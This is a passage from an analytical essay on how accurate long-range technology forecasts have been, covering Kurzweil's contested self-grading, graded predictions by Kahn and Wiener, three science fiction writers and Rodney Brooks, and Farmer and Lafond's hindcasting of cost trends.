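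Nobody has properly done the last two for Kurzweil. Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as a success. He thought that even 30% correct was far better than chance, but when readers asked how he had worked out chance, he said it was a subjective impression. Getting 42% of the statements right is impressive if well-informed people in 1999 would have given them an average probability of 20%, but poor if they would have given 60%.

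Opinions that people wrote down at the time would settle this. One reader remembered marking in the book's margins, in high school, which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Another suggested a much lower bar, a 1998 book of predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle expected the average computer in 2008 to have 128 megabytes of memory, but new computers that year typically had a gigabyte or more. Extending the existing trend would have given a much closer estimate.

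Kurzweil's most celebrated success shows why it is hard to judge afterwards how difficult a prediction was. In 1990 he wrote that early in the next century, portable computers with wireless connections would give people access to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie objected that this was already half true in France, where by 1987 people were using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. That makes the prediction easier than it looks, but perhaps not by as much as Rennie thought. The 1987 newspaper article that Rennie took the figure from also called the same vision "illusory" in the United States, so Kurzweil was going against respectable opinion there.

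### The marks

Kurzweil graded himself twice in 2010. In his reply to Anissimov, he counted 89 of the 108 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as "essentially correct", a total of 102, or 94%. Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and explained each grade. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, the figure his admirers quote. The second list has 39 more predictions than the first but only 25 more successes, so his own score fell by eight points.

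Futurists who grade their own forecasts tend to get similar results. Andy Hines reports in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that he reviewed his 1990s forecasts about 2025 and found 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct.

For the 2013 study, Armstrong broke the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people signed up, and nine submitted a total of 531 assessments. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collect points for good works, made 204 assessments of nearly the same list and was harsher, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to assess, so their figures are less reliable. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an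 acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

The 2020 study was larger, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements about 2019; 24 of them assessed every statement. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported the totals: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Counting the weak marks, false outnumbered true by almost three to one. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. The statement they thought most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

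Kurzweil's lowest mark comes from a software engineer's 2022 review of well-known futurists. The engineer graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and accepted 4 out of 59 as correct. None of the other futurists in the review scored above 10%.

| Grading | Predictions | Graders | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | himself | 94% | 3% |
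| Kurzweil, late 2010 | 147 for 2009 | himself | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 171 for 2009 | volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Software engineer, 2022 | 59 for 1985–2019 | one person | 7% | 93% |

The rest were partially correct in Kurzweil's case and undecided in Armstrong's. The engineer left out predictions that seemed too vague to grade.

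Armstrong's percentages count individual marks, so they don't show how many predictions came true. The engineer pointed out that if you average the marks for each statement about 2019, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". That is a fair correction, but averaging also lowers the share rated "false", because it pulls disputed statements towards the middle. Only 32 statements, or 30%, round to "false", against 52% of the individual marks. The engineer also complained that some volunteers had skipped statements, but Armstrong had checked this and found that leaving out the four who did made no difference to the percentages.

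A better reason for caution is that the volunteers were mostly readers of one forum and often disagreed. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that students who did not own a computer rarely had a problem. The answer depends on what "rarely" means and which students are considered.

### Why one record gives both 86% and 7%

The biggest single drop in Kurzweil's score comes from letting someone else decide what his predictions meant, and much of the gap remains even when late predictions are treated the same way. Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it comes true a year or two after its date. Critics often attack this category, but removing it only lowers his score from 86% to 78%. He doesn't count partly correct predictions as successes. Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years, yet their score for much the same predictions was 42%.

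The choice of predictions matters too. The share of right or mostly right marks from independent graders fell from 42% for the 2009 predictions to 24% for the 2019 ones, so a list that includes the later predictions will score lower. If only "true" counts, not "weakly true", the 24% falls to 12%, which is close to the engineer's 7%.

The engineer also required every part of a compound prediction to be right. Suppose each of a forecaster's predictions has three parts, and each part independently has a 70% chance of coming true. The forecaster would score 70% if graded part by part, but only 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) if graded on whole predictions. Another reader who marked a sample of the 2009 predictions gave Kurzweil 10–20%, where Armstrong had given at least 50%, and attributed most of the difference to this rule.

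Vague wording also helps Kurzweil's score. He predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded this correct, and his evidence included music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also graded correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because he counted cameras and music players as computers. Each reading is defensible on its own, but he chose all of them after the fact, and they nearly always favour him.

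A forecaster shouldn't get credit for something that had already happened, so it helps to check whether the generous reading was already true when Kurzweil made the prediction. In a 2005 talk he said "By 2010 computers will disappear", meaning that they would vanish into clothes and the surroundings. Rennie noted that if smartphones and tablets count, this had happened before the talk, since both were already on sale. Kurzweil's prediction of displays built into glasses has the same problem. He counted it as a success because some existed in 2009, but military pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999.

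### Three predictions, strictly and leniently

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be "commonly" used and that a transition from single-layer chips would be under way. He graded this correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors used stacked layers. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that expected three-dimensional chips to have about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and only 6% of the rest of the chip market. Someone who read the prediction in 1999 would have taken "commonly" to mean chips in general, so on a strict reading it is false. "Weakly false" seems about right, because a lenient grader could say that the transition had begun.

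He also predicted that by 2009 many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, and he graded this essentially correct. His main example of a drone in service was the Raven, which has a wingspan of four and a half feet and carries cameras. The smaller machines he described were still in development. The prediction was false under any reasonable grading rule. Small explosive drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, so he was right about the direction but more than a decade early.

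His most important prediction for AI was that by 2019 an ordinary computer would match the computing power of the human brain. People usually quote it as a $1,000 computer, but in one passage of the 1999 book he gave the price as $4,000, in 1999 dollars. He estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. After inflation, $4,000 in 1999 is about $7,300 in 2023. His 2024 graph peaks at 10¹² calculations per second per dollar, so $7,300 bought at most 7.3 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2023. Four years after the deadline, the computer was still too slow by a factor of almost three. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the $4,000 machine reaches his target in about 2025 and the $1,000 machine in about 2028.

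Under strict rules, the prediction is false and six to nine years late. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ instructions per second, as Moravec estimated, the $4,000 version was true by 2019. The software engineer refused to grade it because raw operations per second are a poor measure of what a computer can do. Although the prediction has a date, a price and a number, graders can reasonably call it true, false or meaningless because nobody can measure the brain's computing speed.

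### Late or wrong?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen and merely early. This is hard to refute, because most of his predictions are of things that stay true once they happen. If graders allow any amount of lateness, his score can only go up. But some of the predictions for 2019 can now be checked again. On a fair reading, none of these had come true by the end of that year:

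| Prediction for 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers make their own art and music in all fields of the arts | True |
| Most business transactions or information enquiries involve a simulated person | Weakly false: chatbots answer a great many questions, but people still buy most things without one |
| People use speech and gestures with computers instead of keyboards | Weakly false: speech is common, but keyboards are still standard |
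| Electronic memory has fully replaced spinning disks | False: data centres still use hard drives |
| Carbon nanotubes are a prevalent material for computer circuits | False |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected by displays at the eye | False |
| Fully convincing virtual touch, over the whole body, is widely available | False |
| Life expectancy is over one hundred | False |

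This is not a random sample, so the proportion of successes means little. The predictions that have come true or moved closest to it are about software, while those that look no nearer depend on new materials, equipment people would have to wear, or biology. A reader of Armstrong's first study likewise noticed in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, and that his software predictions were much better. Several of these, such as usable speech recognition and translation apps, had come true only in the previous few years.

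No single correction fixes all of Kurzweil's dates, because his errors differ too much between fields. If he is ten years early, his predictions for 2019 will come true by 2029, and human-level AI will arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, the 2019 predictions will come true by 2039 and human-level AI will arrive in 2059. When the 2020 results came out, one reader gave the first idea a 15% chance and the second 25%. Progress in AI since then makes 2059 look much too late, but for virtual touch and life expectancy, even doubling the time may not be enough.

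Sometimes the delay has little to do with technology. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. This did not happen until 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools, and then only briefly. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore the pandemic. One reader pointed out that the technology had been good enough for about ten years, but people had not wanted to use it that way. Kurzweil's curves track what computers can do for a given price, not whether people will choose to use them for it.

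### Computing and medicine

Kurzweil's predictions are most accurate where he has a long series of measurements to extend. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. That was roughly right, judging by the peak speed of a $500 graphics card and allowing another $500 for the rest of the machine. He expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012.

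He has done much worse in medicine. He argued in 2010 that medicine had become an information technology since the human genome was sequenced, and would start to improve exponentially, as computing does. On that basis he has long predicted that medicine will soon reach what researchers call "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that death from old age keeps receding.

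In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected to reach it within ten years, by about 2011. By 2016 he was saying 2029. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now says around 2032. His forecast date slipped by 18 years between 2001 and 2016, and by three years in the decade since. The predicted wait grew from ten years in 2001 to 13 in 2016, and is now six. The slower pace since 2016 is some improvement, but a forecaster who has missed by this much needs better evidence for the new date than he had for the old one.

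The data never supported the first date. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. To meet that date, the American rate would have had to increase fivefold in a decade. Instead, American life expectancy was falling by the late 2010s. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) contrasts his forecast of a lifespan of over one hundred with an American figure of 78.9 years, after three years of decline.

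Kurzweil now argues that AI can search through millions of possible drugs and simulate how they work. That may well speed up discovery. But Gefen notes that most treatments aimed at ageing are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary research on people. Researchers still have to wait to find out whether a treatment makes people live longer, and faster computers don't shorten that wait much.

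Kurzweil's record on medical predictions is weak evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029, because that depends on computers and software. It counts more heavily against his 2045 forecast, because connecting brains to computers in the cloud requires the kind of biological and medical progress that he has repeatedly expected too soon.

### A bet with the rules fixed in advance

Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor avoids most of the disputes over his other predictions, because the two men agreed on the rules before either could know the result. The deadline is the end of 2029, with no grace period. Each man put up $10,000, and the total will go, with interest, to the foundation of the winner's choice. Since the stakes were even, Kurzweil presumably put his chance of winning above 50% and Kapor put it below, but we can't tell from the stakes how confident either man was.

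Kurzweil has already argued that a narrow loss would not discredit him. In a film he made about his ideas, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because critics like Kapor think Kurzweil's forecast is off by centuries, if a machine ever passes at all. Kurzweil has a point, since being four years late on a forecast made 27 years ahead would be an excellent result compared with most long-range forecasts. But a prediction of 2037 would have been just as close, and Kurzweil's record should show both the lost bet and the four-year error.

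The test is also harder than it looks, because the computer must rank at least level with two of the three people for how human it seems. If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, the judges could only guess, so it would be equally likely to come first, second, third or last. It would meet this condition only a little more than half the time, with the extra coming from ties, and it would still have to convince two of the three judges. A machine could therefore fail any single test even if Kurzweil were right about AI.

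As of December 2026 the bet is still open. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Kurzweil said that a proper test should last several hours and have a judge who knows what computers can and can't do, and he named chains of reasoning as a key weakness of language models. That weakness has largely gone, which helps his side. The remaining difficulty is passing as an ordinary person for two hours with each judge, and AI companies have little commercial reason to build a machine that hides its abilities to do that. If nobody builds one in time, Kapor could win even though AI does most expert work better than people do.

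## What the records of other long-range forecasters show

Kurzweil is one forecaster who favours one method, so his record is weak evidence of how well other people can forecast over decades. Researchers have also graded predictions from a famous think-tank book, three science fiction writers, a list of well-known futurists, several collections of technology forecasts and a long-running study of political experts. The scores range from 3% to 100%, and as with Kurzweil, much of the spread comes from how the predictions were graded.

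### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, the book that made Kahn the leading figure in futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found about 45 of the 100 forecasts accurate, based on ratings by eight experts. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?", and a 3 meant that the innovation might still happen. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

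The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and widespread business use of computers, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. The fields average only eleven forecasts each, so 80% may mean just nine accurate forecasts, but the gap between fields is still large.

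Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every innovation on the first list was more likely than that, each had a probability above 83%.

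They were overconfident whether they meant 90% or only 75%. Their Brier score is 0.45 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, and always saying 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. They were much less accurate than they thought in the other fields, but they came close in computers and communication, where 90% confidence and 80% accuracy give a respectable 0.17.

### Three science fiction writers

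Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wanted to grade people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. He searched online for the "Big Three" of science fiction, got Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in their non-fiction. He reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). This is a sensible way to avoid choosing forecasters because they were right, but some of that bias may remain, since writers whose ideas aged badly are less likely to be remembered as the Big Three.

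Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted the predictions about technology. Most had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the prediction went beyond the existing trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 meant there was no trend to go on. Karnofsky counted only predictions at least 30 years ahead and left out any that Arb had marked "ambiguous or near miss". The last column below includes those as failures.

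| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) | All, with ambiguous ones counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 28% |

Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition in the works, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. Clarke did worse on Mars, predicting in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over the planet by about 1983. Heinlein also made some correct predictions, including that nobody would have invented time travel.

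Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than their easy ones, when they should have come true less often. This could be chance, because the samples are small. Ten correct predictions out of 21, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 68%. But Arb's graders also knew what had happened, and a prediction that came true in detail may look harder in hindsight than one that failed. Predictions that were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated are too few to help. Of these, Asimov got five of six right, Clarke got six of eleven, and Heinlein missed his only one.

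The right-or-wrong marks are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Arb at first accepted Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes how Jonny Spicer of Sage, a group that works on forecasting tools, had a language model repeat the grading for one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Spicer could match ten of the predictions the model identified to ones Arb had graded, and the model and Arb gave the same score to only seven of them.

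### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky looked at these results and called the track record "fine". The software engineer Dan Luu thinks that futurists' records are poor. He went through Wikipedia's list of futurists and found only three who had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate the percentage that were correct: Kurzweil (7%), the physicist Michio Kaku (3%), and the business author Patrick Dixon (10%). Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book. Most of the other futurists' predictions were too vague or too far in the future to check, and Luu found no correct ones among the few he could check.

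Luu and Arb disagree partly about what to count. Luu treats a near miss as a miss and refuses to grade statements that something "may well" happen, because they can't be false. Arb marked some of those statements as right. It also gave credit for predictions that an existing problem, such as pollution, would become more apparent, which Luu would not have graded. Even counting near misses as failures, Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. At the lenient extreme, The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that a review of H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* found about 80% of its predictions "at least partly" right.

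Karnofsky argues that the three writers got close to half of their predictions right over 30 years or more, even though they were guessing casually, without probabilities or much evidence. He expects recent forecasts of transformative AI to do better because they draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and training in calibration. Even if these forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he thinks people should take seriously the possibility that AI will make this the most important century in history.

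Luu replies that AI forecasters use much the same methods as the old futurists and add probabilities at the end. Luu's main example is Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors, which Karnofsky had summarised. By Luu's account, the report's probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing is free and unlimited. Luu objects that someone who was not an expert on chips forecast the price of computing, a crucial input, and that the precise figures make the result look more certain than it is.

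Luu is right that a probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and that the hit rate of three science fiction writers is very indirect evidence about AI. But Luu also suspected Karnofsky of consistently erring in favour of early AI, and the error seems to have gone the other way. Cotra's original median was about 2050, and AI has since progressed much faster than that implied. Karnofsky's conclusion that forecasts of transformative AI deserved serious attention has held up better than his argument from Asimov.

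As with Kurzweil's scores, a 45% hit rate means very little without knowing how difficult and how confident the predictions were. If informed people at the time would have given each of Asimov's 21 difficult predictions a 15% chance, ten or more would come true by luck less than once in 2,000 tries, assuming independent outcomes. If they would have given each a 50% chance, we should expect about ten to come true. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and judges difficulty by reading the predictions. He deliberately didn't ask Arb to estimate the writers' confidence, because he wanted to know whether people can make interesting predictions that often come true, and he treats overconfidence as a separate fault. That is a fair distinction, but anyone deciding how much to rely on a forecast needs to know both how often such predictions come true and whether the people making them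 are overconfident.

### Getting the date right is harder

Two studies of technology forecasts give accuracies of 14% and 76% at long horizons. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported the lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They graded forecasts that named a year and allowed an error of up to 30% of the horizon, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those further ahead, even though longer horizons allowed larger errors. They excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their result doesn't cover the horizons at which most early forecasts of human-level AI were made.

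The higher figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which examined 81 forecasts of land warfare technology for about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, giving partial credit for partly correct forecasts, and the average score was 0.76.

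The gap arises mostly because the graders used different criteria. Fye and colleagues checked whether something happened close to its predicted date. Kott and Perconti checked whether the predicted technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a fully tested prototype or an experimental system. They therefore gave full credit for technology that appeared fifteen years early or that no army had bought.

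The method was generous in other ways too. When an author wrote that a technology might be possible given enough progress elsewhere, Kott and Perconti changed this to a plain statement that it would be available. This made the forecasts bolder than intended, but it also removed any penalty for vagueness. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on the list predicting them, which they consider the most serious limitation of their study.

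These results suggest that people are much better at forecasting whether a technology will exist than when it will arrive. Muehlhauser had the same impression years earlier after reading many old predictions. He wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists usually judged feasibility better than educated opinion did, but often expected technologies too soon and were poor at foreseeing social effects or commercial success. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to give a date too late as too early, so adding ten years to every forecast would not be a good general correction.

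### Seven obstacles to learning from old forecasts

In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts are. He found it hard to learn much from any of them, and he gives seven reasons.

1. Forecasters word their predictions too vaguely. One from 1964 said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is.
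2. The data needed to check a precise forecast may not exist. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who checked it found figures for other years but not for 2000, and had to guess.
3. Forecasters rarely state how confident they are. Readers of *The Year 2000* have to work out from a second list what "a great likelihood" meant.
4. There is usually no baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations were.
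5. Forecasters have weak incentives to be accurate, and a badly designed score can even reward exaggeration. Suppose that a contest penalises the plain gap between probability and outcome. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. The Brier score squares the gap, which makes the honest answer best: 0.21 against 0.30.
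6. It is hard to tell why some forecasts did better. Forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, so a good score for trend forecasts may just mean that measured things are easier to predict. Randomly assigning methods to forecasters would separate the two explanations.
7. The old forecasts may be too different from the ones people care about now. Knowing how well experts predict which party will hold a majority two elections from now doesn't tell anyone much about AI.

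The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of the other problems. Starting in the 1980s, he asked experts on world politics for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Someone guessing at random would get that question right a third of the time, which gives a baseline. The forecasts were for one to 25 years ahead. People often cite Tetlock's 2005 book for the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect.

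*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) reports 25-year results for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at shorter horizons. So expertise can help on at least some questions even after 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, for which "no change" is already a very good forecast. Forecasting human-level AI means predicting a change that has never happened before.

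### A sceptic keeps score

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a founder of the company that makes the Roomba, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In others he gives a year by which it will happen, and in a few he predicts that it won't happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

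In his latest yearly review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his 2018 predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more predictions early, some of them 18 months before their dates, which left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He was wrong about one of the seven, a prediction that suborbital tourist flights would take off more than once a week by 2026.

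This is a better record than most, partly because Brooks wrote down dates and can compare them with what companies were promising at the time. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2027" is correct whether the event happens in 2027, in 2060 or never. The electric car prediction was right, yet someone who took 2027 as an estimate would have been badly misled. Brooks now calls that date "probably wildly optimistic".

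Brooks also reads some of his predictions generously, as Kurzweil does. In 2018 he expected the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. The timing was good, but language models are deep learning. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo's service already looks very much like that, but Brooks puts the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" because remote staff can step in when a car needs help. He sometimes judges himself more strictly. He counted Waymo's cars when judging his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, which made that prediction more likely to fail.

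Brooks was most reliable in predicting how slowly machines would spread through homes, streets and space, where Kurzweil was least reliable. Even there he missed the rapid growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, from a total of 46 when he made his list to 582 eight years later. He admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing, so his record gives little reason to doubt fast progress in software. His five new predictions, for the ten years to 2036, will be harder to grade because they mostly lack dates for particular events. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

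### What went with accuracy

Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. In Fye and colleagues' study, the success rate fell by more than half beyond ten years, and Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than his predictions for 2009. Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the graders and rules are the same. But people ask different questions at different horizons. A forecast for next year is often about a product that already exists in a laboratory, while a forecast for 2050 may depend on a discovery that nobody has made. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from differences in what was forecast rather than how far ahead.

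Fye and colleagues also found that, of nine attributes, only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. In an earlier report for the US defence department, one of them, Carie Mullins, found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The two publications come from the same research effort, so neither independently confirms the other.

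Extending a trend can also go badly wrong. Luu points out that Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) based its forecasts on several exponential trends, such as population growth, that were about to slow down. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Testing how well the curve fitted past data would not reveal either error.

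The evidence that domain knowledge helps is weaker. Luu found that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth. The programmer Steve Yegge got half of his nine 2004 predictions about technology right under strict rules, and Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had done well, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead. Domain knowledge also didn't prevent Steve Ballmer, another Microsoft leader, from saying that the iPhone had no chance of significant market share. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his settled bets with a different method. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it, which produces an excellent record but almost never predicts a big change before it is obvious.

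Tetlock's specialists are better evidence because he did not choose them for their accuracy, but their advantage depended on the question. Knowing a subject may help most by showing people when not to make a forecast. In 2018, Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left that prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

The most consistent pattern is that people forecast information technology better than other technology. Albright found this pattern in forecasts from 1967. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Albright's explanation is that computers and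 communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

That is more encouraging for forecasts of what computers will cost and where people will use them than for forecasts of human-level AI. Forecasters in the 1960s had no comparable measure of how far machines were from general intelligence. Simon and Good were also experts making forecasts about computers, and the machines they predicted did not arrive on time.

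## How to test a trend before extending it for decades

Forecasters have done best with computers, probably because computing had a measured trend to extend. But trends can stop, and a good fit to past data doesn't show when they will. A better test is hindcasting, which compares forecasts made from past data with what followed. Repeating it for many products and starting years shows how large the errors usually are after five, ten or twenty years.

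Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trends in the costs of 53 products, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. They begin by comparing three sources of electricity. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend. Solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Nuclear power came into use at about the same time as solar panels, but its electricity became two or three times more expensive. A sceptic could reasonably ask why coal should not start getting cheaper, and solar stop, over the next twenty years.

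### Thousands of forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a product's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average change of recent years. Most people who extend Moore's law instead draw a straight line through all the points on a log chart, which assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they don't return, so every shock shifts the whole future path. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short horizons.

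For each forecast, Farmer and Lafond used only six years of costs, which give five yearly changes. Using so little data let them start forecasts from many past years, and they made 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. These forecasts are far from independent, because one from 1980 to 1990 and one from 1981 to 1990 share nearly all the same shocks. They therefore simulated many artificial sets of cost histories, made forecasts from them in the same way, and checked whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

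The errors grew with the horizon much as the random walk implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a bad year makes the next one more likely to be bad. Allowing for this made the model match the errors well at nearly every horizon, but the strength of the correlation was chosen to produce that match. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, where there were fewer products to test.

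Farmer and Lafond started with 66 products and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this from each product's whole history, including the years their test treated as unknown. A forecaster in the past could not have done that, and might have extended a promising early trend in a product that later stopped improving. The result therefore shows how far costs strayed from their trends among products that kept getting cheaper, but not how likely a new product is to be one of them.

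This matters a lot for a new measure of AI ability with three or four years of data, but little for computer hardware, whose costs have fallen for many decades.

### How fast the error grows

If shocks are independent, the typical error in the log of the cost is:

$$\text{spread} = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

Here $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $\tau$ is the horizon in years and $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The $\tau$ under the root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel, so on their own they would make the error grow only with the square root of the horizon. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the yearly rate, a mistake that repeats every year and so grows in proportion to the horizon. The two sources contribute equally when the horizon is as long as the data, and beyond that the misjudged rate dominates.

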